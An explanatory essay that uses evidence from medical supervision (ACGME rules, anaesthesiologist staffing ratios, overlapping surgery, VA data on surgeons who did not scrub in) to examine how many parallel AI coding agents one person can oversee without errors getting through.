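# What clinical supervision shows about how many AI agents one person can oversee

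## How senior doctors supervise trainees, and what an oversight ratio measures

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human input at each step. One person can start several agents and check on each in turn, as many software developers now do. Nobody has settled how many agents a person can oversee before mistakes start to get through. Hospitals have decades of data on a similar arrangement, in which one fully trained doctor is responsible for the work of several less experienced clinicians who act largely on their own.

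Accounts of current practice with agents come mostly from toolmakers and users. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an undated Jellyfish Research analysis of thirty days of records from the coding agent Claude Code, found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at the same time and that 4.7% reached four or more. The records count sessions and miss any helper agents that a session starts by itself, so the real numbers may be higher. Superset reported in *managing coding agents in parallel* that its own staff could each manage five to seven agents reliably and were aiming for 100 each by the end of 2026. The company says the obstacle is that a human has to review every agent's code and decide what the agent does next. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) likewise argues that starting more agents is easy but all the judgement still passes through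 one person. Osmani's *Your parallel Agent limit* repeats the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11 in the morning. None of these sources counts the errors that got past the person in charge, though hospital researchers have tried to count such errors in medicine.

### Who does what in a hospital

On a general medical ward in a US teaching hospital, an intern, who is a qualified doctor in the first year of specialist training, does most of the daily work for each patient. A trainee in the second or third year supervises one or more interns (Americans call all these trainees residents). The senior doctor, or attending, has finished training and is responsible for every patient the team treats. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US training programmes, sets much of this division of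 labour. Its rules for general hospital medicine, *Internal Medicine* (2026), require trainees to write all the orders for their own patients. They also require the senior doctor and the trainees to visit the patients together on rounds as often as the patients' changing needs demand. Between rounds, trainees usually make decisions without the senior doctor present.

An operating theatre has two supervisors with separate jobs. One of them, the senior surgeon, may run two theatres at once, which is called overlapping surgery. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) describes how junior surgeons begin the non-critical parts of one operation while the senior surgeon completes the critical parts of another next door. The systematic review *Ethics in the operating room* says the juniors stay for the whole operation, while the senior surgeon performs or oversees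 only the most important or difficult parts.

The anaesthesiologist, the doctor who keeps the patient unconscious and stable, can cover even more operations at once. A nurse anaesthetist, an assistant or a trainee stays with each patient while the anaesthesiologist moves between theatres. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for this "medical direction" of two, three or four cases at a time. *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, from the Medicare claims contractor Noridian, lists the conditions: the doctor must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthetic plan, take part personally in putting the patient under and waking them, check on the case frequently, and remain physically present and available. The federal regulation, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Conditions for payment*, requires the doctor to take part personally in "the most demanding aspects of the anesthesia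 plan". Both the surgeon's arrangement and the anaesthesiologist's depend on knowing in advance when the dangerous moments will come.

That is harder in an intensive care unit, where patients can deteriorate at any hour. Nurses stay close to the bedside, trainees examine the patients and adjust treatment, and an intensivist (a senior doctor who specialises in intensive care) leads the team. ACGME expects most of the doctors who supervise general medical trainees in these units to be intensivists. Trainees spend between two and six months of a three-year programme in intensive care, so the intensivist is constantly getting to know new ones.

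### Levels of supervision, and how trainees earn autonomy

For every specialty, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) set three levels of supervision:

- **Direct supervision.** The supervising doctor is physically present for the key portions of the work, or watches it live over a telecommunication link.
- **Indirect supervision.** The supervising doctor is neither present nor watching, but is immediately available to give guidance and to step in directly.
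- **Oversight.** The supervising doctor is available to review the work and gives feedback after the patient has received the care.

ACGME uses "oversight" more narrowly than the term "oversight ratio" does, which means the number of workers, or of cases they are handling, that one supervisor is responsible for at a time. Later review is also indirect supervision in the wider sense, since nobody senior watches the work as it happens. All three ACGME levels have rough counterparts with AI agents. A developer who approves each command before the agent runs it is supervising directly. A developer who lets the agent run and answers its questions is supervising indirectly, and one who reads only the finished code is reviewing afterwards.

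An intern must start under direct supervision. On general medical wards, an intern who has shown enough skill to move on must still have a supervising doctor who can come to the bedside immediately. After that, the programme director and senior doctors grant independence gradually. The director assesses each trainee against the Milestones, ACGME's staged descriptions of competence in each specialty. The level of supervision also depends on the patient, so a trainee may work alone with one patient and under a senior doctor's supervision with a sicker one. ACGME calls this "conditional independence". It requires each programme to set out when a trainee must contact the supervisor, and each trainee to know the limits of their authority. Supervisor and trainee must also work together long enough for the supervisor to judge what the trainee can do.

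These rules leave much to judgement. In September 2026 ACGME published a major revision for comment. The draft *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would require every programme to have a written policy on how it decides that a trainee is ready. For example, the draft's guidance suggests that a trainee could do a procedure under indirect supervision after a set number of successful supervised attempts. In practice, the decision is often more personal. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* (Mookerjee, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which senior doctors gave autonomy based on how much they trusted the trainee, and other surveys in which trainees wanted less supervision than their seniors wanted to give. Two trainees at the same official level may therefore have quite different amounts of autonomy, and a study that records only the official level will miss this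 difference.

### Four quantities behind one ratio

People who ask how many workers one supervisor can handle often run together four things that can move separately.

**Workers per supervisor** is the simplest of them. In outpatient clinics, ACGME allows at most four trainees or other learners for each supervising doctor. A doctor who supervises more than two cannot look after other patients at the same time, so the permitted ratio depends on what else the supervisor is doing. ACGME's list of limits includes no such number for hospital wards. Instead, ACGME asks programmes to "monitor and limit" the number of senior doctors and trainees who have to deal with one another.

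**Cases per supervisor** is the number of patients a supervisor is responsible for, regardless of how many workers share them. A second- or third-year trainee may be responsible for at most 14 patients when supervising one intern, and at most 20 when supervising several. Medicare's limit of four simultaneous anaesthetics is also a limit on cases per supervisor.

**Cases per worker**, or workload, is the number of cases handled by the person doing the work. An intern may provide ongoing care for no more than 10 patients and may normally take on no more than five new patients per admitting day.

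**Hours of the day with a supervisor present** can change while all the other numbers stay the same. Suppose a ward has a senior doctor in the building from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and a trainee who can phone that doctor at home overnight. If the hospital hires hospitalists (senior doctors who look after only inpatients) to cover the ward around the clock, the hours of presence rise from 10 to 24, but each trainee's list of patients stays the same. Many hospitals have done something like this, and Mookerjee and colleagues note that round-the-clock hospitalists became more common after limits on trainees' hours came in.

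The ward limits show how easily these numbers can diverge. The table lists what the limits allow as a supervising trainee takes on more interns.

| Interns under one supervising trainee | Most patients for the supervising trainee | Most patients per intern, shared equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |

With one intern, who can treat at most 10 patients, the supervising trainee treats up to four alone. Going from two interns to four doubles the workers per supervisor, leaves the cases per supervisor at 20 and halves the cases per worker. If a study found fewer errors in the team with four interns, that would not show that one supervisor can safely oversee twice as many people, because each intern would also have had half as many patients.

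The limits are rules, not measurements of where danger begins. ACGME concedes that it cannot set the right number of patients for every circumstance, and it lets programmes relax some limits for experienced third-year trainees. Evidence of where danger begins has to come from patient outcomes.

### How researchers measure harm

Researchers can count errors directly by having an observer follow the clinicians, or by having reviewers read the records afterwards and judge what went wrong. These studies often focus on serious medical errors, meaning those that cause harm or have substantial potential to cause it. The method is sensitive because it includes mistakes that hurt nobody, but it relies on the reviewers' judgement and on what the staff wrote down. People may also behave differently when observed.

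Complications, such as infections or bleeding after surgery, are closer to what patients care about. Large studies usually take them from the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge, and coding varies. Deaths are much harder to miscount, but they are rare on most wards and depend mainly on how ill the patient was to begin with, so a study needs many patients to detect a modest effect of supervision. Length of stay is available for every patient but is hard to interpret, because a shorter stay can mean that doctors made decisions faster or that the patient went home too early.

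Whether supervision appears to work can depend on what a study measures. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) reviewed 17 studies that compared supervised clinicians with clinicians who had less supervision or none. Supervision improved the process of care, such as whether staff followed guidelines or compressed the chest deeply enough during resuscitation, in 12 of the 14 studies that measured it. It improved patients' health in only three of the six studies that measured that. Better process may not lead to better health, or the six studies may have been too small to detect an improvement. Eight of the 17 studies also compared one group of staff before and after supervision began, so other changes during that time could explain their results. The review covers whether supervision helps, but not how many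 clinicians one supervisor can oversee.

Researchers can report the same change in ways that sound very different. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication when the anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations at a time, compared with 5.75% at more than three and up to four. That is a relative increase of about 14%, but an absolute increase of 0.69 percentage points, or one more patient harmed in roughly every 145. A patient deciding about one operation may care more about the absolute figure, while a health system has to multiply it by all its operations. Kheterpal, one of the study's authors, spoke in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* of reducing harm for "hundreds of thousands of patients".

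Many studies report an **odds ratio** instead. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. At 5.06% the odds are 5.06 to 94.94, or 0.053, and at 5.75% they are 0.061. Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.14, and the published figure is 1.15 after statistical adjustment. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events like these, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk, but for common events it makes the difference look larger. If half of all patients recover without a treatment, an odds ratio of 2.47 in its favour means that 71% recover with it. That is 42% more patients, although a reader could easily take 2.47 to mean two and a half times as many.

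A **confidence interval** gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study, if the study's assumptions hold. Two studies in the review by Snowdon and colleagues tested whether more patients survived with good brain function when hospital resuscitation teams went over their performance afterwards with a more experienced clinician. Among 746 adults, the odds ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.48. The best estimate is almost no effect, but the data also fit odds of a good result 30% lower or 48% higher, so this is only weak evidence that these sessions do nothing. Among 119 children, the odds ratio was 2.47, with an interval from 1.05 to 5.78. That interval barely excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and it includes both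 very small and very large benefits.

A **confounder**, a factor linked to both the level of supervision and the outcome, can create an apparent effect or hide a real one even when the interval is narrow. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, raised this problem with a study of 87,000 operations, which did not show how complex the overlapping work was or how experienced the people doing it were. If surgeons leave only their best trainees alone, and only with the easier parts, operations with an absent surgeon will look safer than they would if surgeons left at random. Absence can also look more harmful than it is, because patients who arrive at night may be sicker and the senior doctor is more likely to be at home then. Researchers can compare patients who are alike in recorded factors such as age, illness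 and type of operation, but assigning supervision at random tends to even out unrecorded factors as well.

Doctors and researchers have drawn three conclusions from studies that use these measures. Some hold that giving a supervisor more workers or cases harms patients, and that the harm is small for each patient but adds up across a health system to a large one. Others hold that trainees who know their limits and can get help immediately do about as well when no senior doctor is watching them. Still others think safety depends mostly on the workload of the person doing the work, which includes both the number of patients and the hours on duty, which the ACGME caps at an average of 80 a week.

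## The view that spreading supervisors thinner harms patients

In the United States, the supervision of trainees became a public issue after the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student. She went to New York Hospital on the night of 4 March 1984 with a fever and jerking movements. An intern and a second-year trainee examined her and consulted a senior doctor by phone. They gave her pethidine, an opioid that can react fatally with the antidepressant she was taking. When nurses reported that Zion had become agitated, the intern, who was covering dozens of other patients, ordered restraints and a sedative without going back to see her. Her temperature rose above 41°C and she died the next morning. Experts still disagree about the exact cause of her death.

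A grand jury did not charge the doctors with crimes, but it criticised a system that left inexperienced trainees to work very long shifts with little supervision. New York's health commissioner then appointed an expert committee, usually known as the Bell Commission after its chairman, the physician Bertrand Bell. In 1989 the state adopted the committee's main proposals, which limited trainees to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and required hospitals to have experienced doctors on site around the clock to supervise them.

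The limit on hours got most of the attention, which Bell thought was a mistake. Bell's 1993 letter in the medical journal JAMA was titled *Supervision, Not Regulation of Hours, Is the Key to Improving the Quality of Patient Care*. On this reading, a rested intern could have made the same decisions about Zion, and a senior doctor at the bedside might have changed them. But the intern was also responsible for a great many patients, so workload could explain the death too, and a single case cannot show which explanation is right.

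### Malpractice claims and error reports

Malpractice claims provide many more cases. For *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), doctors reviewed closed claims from five US insurers and found 240 in which a trainee had played an important part in a harmful error. Lack of supervision contributed to 54% of these errors, compared with 7% of the errors that involved no trainee. Poor handovers, where responsibility for a patient passes from one clinician to another, contributed to 20% of the errors involving trainees and 12% of the others. The 7% is a weak benchmark, because fully trained doctors do not normally have a supervisor who could fail them. But the reviewers could have blamed the trainee's judgement or skill alone, so the 54% is stronger evidence.

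*Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Involving Surgical Residents* (Thiels, Choudhry and colleagues, 2018), a later study of surgery, gives a similar figure. Of the 87 lawsuits it found over ten years, 48 (55%) cited a lack of direct supervision by the senior surgeon. These figures partly reflect the arguments of patients' lawyers, who have good reason to accuse the senior doctor as well as the trainee.

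Neither study can show how much risk an absent supervisor adds, because claims leave out the far larger number of patients whom unsupervised trainees treated without incident. If senior doctors were absent for half of everything trainees do and also absent in half of the claims, their absence would not be linked to any extra risk. Reviewers who already know that a patient came to harm may also be quicker to decide that someone senior should have been there.

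Hospital records solve the first of these problems because they cover every patient. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* (Ikeda, Koike and colleagues, 2025) examined 100,093 operations at a Japanese university hospital, where one senior anaesthesiologist may supervise up to three trainees. Staff reported drug errors in 0.04% of operations where a senior anaesthesiologist worked alone and in about 0.11% of those where a supervised trainee gave the anaesthetic. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 2.7 times as high with a trainee in the third to fifth year after qualifying (95% interval 1.3 to 6.8) and 3.3 times as high with one in the first two years (1.5 to 8.4).

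So supervision at this hospital did not bring trainees' work up to their seniors' standard, at least in the errors that staff reported. The intervals are wide because only six errors occurred in the senior-only operations. The comparison may also be unfair to the trainees, since a senior working alone has no colleague present who might report a slip. Ikeda and colleagues had no usable data on how closely the seniors supervised, so they could not test whether errors rose when one senior had three trainees instead of one.

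Anaesthesiologists often cite a study by Silber and colleagues (2000), which compared cases directed by an anaesthesiologist with cases that were not. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Physician Anesthesiologist Care Decreases Risk of Death and Complications* (2021) summarises it as showing that anaesthesiologists prevented almost seven deaths in every 1,000 cases with a complication. The society represents anaesthesiologists, and "prevented" assumes that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike. Even if they were, comparing cases with and without a supervisor does not show how many cases one supervisor can safely oversee.

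### One anaesthesiologist, up to four operations

The best evidence on that question is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, which Burns, Kheterpal and colleagues published in 2022. They started with 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery other than heart surgery between 2010 and 2017, and analysed 578,815 of them from 23 US hospitals. An anaesthesiologist directed the care in every operation, but the number of other operations the doctor was directing at the same time varied.

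That number often changes during an operation, as other patients arrive and leave. Burns and colleagues therefore used the times at which anaesthesiologists signed in and out of each case to calculate an average for every patient, weighted by time. Take an operation that lasts 120 minutes. If the anaesthesiologist covers three operations for 80 of those minutes and four for the other 40, the average is

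(3 × 80 + 4 × 40) ÷ 120 = 400 ÷ 120 ≈ 3.3.

This patient goes into the top group, with more than three and up to four operations, although the anaesthesiologist covered only three most of the time. That group therefore includes many patients whose anaesthesiologist never covered four operations for long, so the results cannot show what happens when an anaesthesiologist covers four all day.

The researchers then used propensity-score matching, which compared patients with similar estimated chances of ending up in each group. They estimated those chances from the recorded facts about each patient, operation and hospital. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

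| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Extra patients harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) | About 1 in 530 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) | About 1 in 145 |

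The risk rises at each step, and it rises more at the second. From the middle group to the top group it rises by 0.5 percentage points, or one more bad outcome in every 200 patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports an odds ratio of 1.10 for that step, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.16. If stretching the supervisor were the cause, we would expect harm to increase with the number of operations covered, as it does here. If it was the cause, about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the top group would have avoided death or a major complication had their anaesthesiologist covered no more than two operations.

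A further 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who was covering only their operation. The main results do not compare them with the other groups. The University of Michigan gives an overall rate of 5.19% for all four groups. If the published percentages were simple shares of the patients, this group's rate would be about 4.8%, slightly lower than the 5.06% for two operations. But the percentages are adjusted for risk, so the estimate is rough, and the true rate could be above or below 5.06%. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, since a doctor may be directing just one operation because the patient is unusually ill, and matching can correct for that only as far as the illness is recorded.

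### When two patients need the same doctor

People who hold this view think the harm occurs when two patients need the same anaesthesiologist at once. An anaesthesiologist can safely cover several patients as long as they need attention at different times.

Such conflicts increase faster than the number of patients. Suppose each patient needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time, at random moments. With two patients, both need the doctor at once 1% of the time. At least two need the doctor at once 2.8% of the time with three patients, and 5.2% of the time with four. Doubling the patients from two to four makes conflicts about five times as common because the number of pairs that can conflict rises from one to six.

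Real operating theatres are worse than this in one respect, because the demands do not come at random. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, examined a year of records from 24 theatres at a Philadelphia hospital, covering 15,656 cases. For each minute of the day, they counted how many patients were at a critical point that required an anaesthesiologist in the room. Critical points included putting a patient under, waking them, turning them face down, and emergencies such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes. They defined a supervision lapse as at least five minutes with more patients at critical points than anaesthesiologists, and worked out how often lapses would have occurred.

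At least one lapse would have occurred on 35% of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two theatres, and on 99% of days with one for every three, even if every anaesthesiologist who was free helped a colleague. For example, if one doctor is treating a patient who cannot breathe properly and another is covering a patient who is waking up, a third patient who is ready for anaesthesia has to wait.

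Demand almost always peaked before 8 a.m., when many theatres start their first cases together. Anaesthetising each first patient occupied the anaesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes. At one to three, 99% of days had a lapse. Excluding the early period lowered that share to 62%, and excluding staff breaks as well lowered it to 14%. At one to two, the share was 2% without the early period and 0% without breaks as well. A department could therefore avoid most lapses by staggering the first operations or by bringing in extra anaesthesiologists for an hour each morning, although at one to three it would also need more staff to cover lunch. An earlier French simulation, by Paoletti and Marty (2007), had similar results. At one to two, it predicted a probability of lapses between 14% and 87%. The risk was lower in larger groups of theatres, and much lower when one anaesthesiologist had no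 assigned theatre and could go wherever help was needed.

"Lapse" is too strong a word for this evidence. Epstein and Dexter calculated when anaesthesiologists would have been in short supply, but did not record whether any patient went without one. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead, writing for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, pointed out that staff may delay a case until the anaesthesiologist is available. That is easy when the patient is still awake and waiting, and Epstein and Dexter themselves say that much of the effect is late starts. Staff cannot delay when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, but such emergencies made up only about 15% of the critical minutes.

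Delays may explain why the effects in the two studies differ so much in size. Going from two theatres per anaesthesiologist to three made a lapse almost certain on any given day in Philadelphia, but the closest equivalent step in the study by Burns and colleagues raised deaths and complications by only a relative 4%. In most lapses, the patient probably waits or the nurse anaesthetist manages alone. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought that experienced nurse anaesthetists could start and finish straightforward cases without an anaesthesiologist in the room, if one was immediately available.

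The timing of harm does not quite fit the explanation either. Epstein and Dexter cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which operations that began after 3 p.m. had the highest proportion of adverse events. If competition for the anaesthesiologist were the main danger, one might expect the worst results in the morning rush, when the day's first cases begin. Tiredness or sicker patients in the afternoon could outweigh the effect of that rush. Still, nobody has yet shown that the harmed patients were the ones whose anaesthesiologist was needed elsewhere at the time.

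### Objections to the anaesthesia study

The most serious objection is that the groups may still have differed after matching. Hospitals that routinely give one anaesthesiologist four operations may also have fewer nurses on the wards or less experienced surgeons. The researchers matched on hospital characteristics, but only those in the records. A standard calculation, the E-value, estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the results. A factor that made both heavy coverage and a bad outcome about 1.5 times as likely could account for the entire 14% increase in the top group relative to the comparison group. For the 4% increase in the middle group, about 1.2 times would be enough. Unrecorded differences of that size between hospitals are quite plausible, so the 4% increase is much less certain than the 14% one.

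Hidden differences could also have made the harm look smaller than it is. Kheterpal told the University of Michigan that anaesthesiologists have long thought four operations at once should be "reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If doctors choose easier patients when covering four operations, the top group should have had fewer complications than the others, but it had more.

The study also excludes operations at night and at weekends, when fewer colleagues are around to help, and any case in which trainees provided a quarter or more of the care. The people at the bedside were therefore mostly nurse anaesthetists, who are fully qualified. Trainees would probably need the supervisor more often, so the safe number might be lower for them, but we can't confirm that from this study. No anaesthesiologist in the study averaged more than four operations at once, the Medicare limit,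 so extending the curve to ten or twenty would be guesswork.

Burns and Kheterpal accept most of these limits. Burns said the results were important but applied only to teams with one anaesthesiologist and up to four operations, and Kheterpal wanted other researchers to replicate them. Kheterpal also said the extra risk has to be weighed against lower costs and better access to surgery. No second study of comparable size seems to have appeared between 2023 and late 2026, so the case for a link between ratios and harm in the operating theatre still depends heavily on this one dataset.

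### Surgeons with two theatres

Surgeons who run overlapping operations offer a separate test, but the parallel is inexact because the senior surgeon usually does the hardest part in person. When that surgeon is late, the patient lacks both a supervisor and the most skilled operator.

Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without admitting liability, according to Pandit and colleagues. They also cite a US Senate report that described surgeons who divided their attention between theatres for hours, and some who could not return to the first patient when called. Much of the dispute is about which parts of an operation are critical, because the surgeon usually decides.

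Pandit and colleagues doubt that overlapping even saves time. They imagine two theatres, each open for eight hours, with 90-minute operations and 30 minutes of cleaning between them. The theatres can complete four operations each, and staggering the operations so that one surgeon can move between them doesn't raise the total. In three studies of real lists, the two theatres completed between 17% and 43% fewer operations than two ordinary lists would have. The surgeon is busier, but the rest of the staff spend more time waiting. Overlapping does save a hospital money if it can employ fewer senior surgeons, and *Ethics in the operating room* lists other arguments in favour, including that juniors need the chance to do more advanced surgery.

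The studies disagree on safety. Pandit and colleagues cite a study of hip surgery that found more complications when operations overlapped, and a literature review that did not raise the same concern. The study of 87,000 operations that Lynde and colleagues criticised found fewer complications with more overlap. Lynde and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison is flawed, because it is hard to see how a surgeon's absence could help a patient. The study did not adjust for patients' existing illnesses, and a surgeon who is worried about a patient is unlikely to schedule another operation at the same time.

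The most informative comparison appeared in JAMA in 2019 and covered more than 60,000 operations. The Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) reports that it found no increase in deaths or complications across all patients. But outcomes were worse for patients having coronary bypass surgery and for those at high risk because of their age and existing illnesses. Among the high-risk patients, 5.8% died after overlapping operations, compared with 4.7% after non-overlapping ones, or about one more death for every 90 high-risk patients. GBH's *Double-booked surgeons* (2019) quotes Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, as saying that no other study had looked at these groups separately.

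Findings in subgroups are more likely to be due to chance than a study's main result, since researchers can divide patients in many ways. But the competing-demands explanation would predict this pattern. A healthy patient having a routine operation seldom needs the senior surgeon unexpectedly, so the surgeon is rarely absent at the wrong moment, whereas a frail patient may need the surgeon at any point. An average across all patients can then show no harm even though a minority are in danger. Kheterpal similarly told the University of Michigan that patients who are medically complex or facing high-risk surgery may want to ask their anaesthesia team how it usually works.

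## The view that trainees who can call for help need little direct watching

Since Libby Zion's death, US hospitals have supervised trainees more closely, and some doctors who train others think this has gone too far. They argue that a supervisor should carefully choose cases the trainee is ready for, stay within reach, and otherwise let the trainee act. *The autonomy crisis* (2018), published in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, questions an assumption it finds in many US regulations, that less oversight leads to more errors. It concedes that a trainee left alone without enough training or guidance is likely to do badly. Supporters of this view take that as a reason to choose cases well, and they doubt that watching the routine ones adds much.

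If they are right, the number of trainees one senior doctor can oversee depends mainly on how often those trainees need to call.

### A trial on general medical wards

The best evidence for this view from ordinary wards is a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. For *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) had 22 senior doctors each work for two weeks under one arrangement and two weeks under another, in random order. With this crossover design, neither arrangement can look safer just because it had better doctors.

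In both arms, the senior doctor saw newly admitted patients with the team. In the increased-supervision arm, the senior doctor also joined the trainees' morning rounds on patients already on the ward. In the standard arm, the trainees did those rounds by themselves, but the senior doctor examined the same patients separately, discussed them with the trainees later in the day and was available in between. Even the standard arm involved a lot of supervision, so the trial cannot show what happens when a senior doctor is only available by phone.

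MedPath's *Effect intensive inpatient supervision medical errors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes how nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for errors, and how doctors who did not know which arm a patient was in classified what the nurses found. The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). There were 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95% interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under increased supervision (95% interval 76.9 to 104.0). If the two arrangements were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (P = .21). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below one in 20.

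Claire Ciarkowski, a hospitalist at the University of Utah, concluded in a summary for other hospitalists that a senior doctor's presence on rounds "does not improve patient safety". That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the error rate was 15% lower when the senior doctor was present. If that difference is real, a ward of 20 patients would have one fewer error every three days.

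By a rough calculation that treats the two arms as separate groups and combines their published intervals, the data fit anything from about 41% fewer errors with increased supervision to about 10% more. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, such as halving the number of errors, but it settles little else. By the same method, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it was more than a third. To have the same chance of detecting a 15% reduction, Finn and colleagues would have needed five to six times as many patients. In Physician's Weekly's *Effects of increased inpatient attending physician supervision*, Finn adds that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either, but 1,259 patients are far too few to detect a modest change in deaths.

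Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose programme emphasises autonomy, so its trainees may be unusually good at working alone. Each senior doctor supervised one team in both arms of the trial. Skipping morning rounds frees some of the doctor's time, but nobody tested whether the doctor could safely use it to supervise a second team.

### Operations in which the senior surgeon did not take part

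Surgery is a harder test of this view, because a trainee can do damage before there is time to call anyone. The largest studies use records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. For each operation the VA samples, a nurse records whether the senior surgeon "scrubbed", meaning washed and put on sterile clothing to take part.

In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,319,020 operations from 2004 to 2019. Trainees performed 138,750 of them without a scrubbed senior surgeon. The researchers matched these with similar operations performed by a trainee and a senior surgeon together and, separately, by a senior surgeon without a trainee. Deaths and complications were about the same in both comparisons. Trainees without a scrubbed senior were slower than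 senior surgeons working without a trainee (a median of 80 minutes, against 70) but slightly faster than trainees and seniors operating together (71 minutes, against 73). The researchers concluded that efforts to give trainees more autonomy "are both safe and needed".

A year later, another team used the same records and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues examined 862,425 non-emergency operations in which a trainee was the main surgeon. They estimated that deaths, complications and readmissions would all have been more common if the seniors who scrubbed in had not. They also discuss a later VA study of core general surgery operations, such as removing an appendix or repairing a hernia, which found no significant difference between matched patients.

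| Study | Operations without a scrubbed senior | Comparison | Deaths within 30 days | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oliver and colleagues | 138,750 | Matched with trainee and senior operating together | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.97 to 1.11) | Odds ratio 0.97 (0.95 to 1.00) |
| Core general surgery | 11,181 | Matched with trainee and senior operating together | About 1% in each group | About 7% in each group |
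| Kashner and colleagues | 128,428 | Operations with a scrubbed senior, if the senior had not scrubbed | 14.2% more (0.3% to 29.9%) | 7.9% more (2.0% to 14.0%) |

The results can all be correct because the researchers asked different questions. Imagine a surgeon who oversees 100 operations and lets trainees do the 15 most routine ones alone. Patients in those 15 might do equally well whether or not the surgeon scrubs in, while the surgeon's help might save lives in the other 85. Oliver and colleagues studied cases like the 15, which seniors had released to trainees, and asked whether having the senior scrub in would have improved them. Kashner and colleagues asked what would have happened if seniors had also released cases like the other 85. Seniors in the Kashner study kept about 85% of the operations, and these were more complex on average.

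Kashner and colleagues cite a commentary by Terhune, who suggested that the matched VA studies found no difference because surgeons were making the right choices about when not to scrub. If so, the studies support the part of the view that concerns choosing cases, but they are also a reason not to assume that seniors could skip scrubbing for many more operations with equally good results.

That warning rests on an uncertain estimate. Kashner and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 operations seniors scrubbed for, about two more patients would have died if the seniors had not scrubbed, on top of the 14.5 who did die. Across the VA over 15 years, that comes to 13,700 additional deaths, with an interval from 270 to 28,800. The lower end is close to zero. The estimate also depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because in the raw figures 1.5% of patients died when the senior scrubbed,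 compared with 1.2% when the senior did not. Seniors scrub for sicker patients and harder operations, so some adjustment is necessary. However, Kashner and colleagues had too few released cases to match one to each kept case, so they used a regression model, which estimates results for the hardest operations partly from easier ones. Their tests found no sign of remaining confounders, but they acknowledge that such tests can detect bias but not rule it out.

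The results varied by specialty. Scrubbing had the largest estimated benefits in chest, blood vessel and orthopaedic surgery. In general surgery the estimate slightly favoured not scrubbing, but its interval included no effect, which fits the other study's matched result for core general surgery. However, regression on all 109,707 patients in that other study gave 12% higher odds of a complication without a scrubbed senior, so the choice of method matters even within one study. Oddly, more urology patients died when the senior scrubbed, which Kashner and colleagues do not explain. This could be chance, or urologists may scrub for patients who are sicker in ways that the records miss, in which case the estimates for other specialties may be biased in the same way.

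In 90.7% of the operations where the senior surgeon was not scrubbed, that surgeon was still in the room, and in the rest was elsewhere in the surgical suite and immediately available. Most of these trainees therefore had a senior watching them who could not take over at once, which would usually count as direct supervision under the ACGME definitions. The VA studies provide a lot of evidence about whether the supervisor needs to join in, but very little about whether the supervisor needs to be there.

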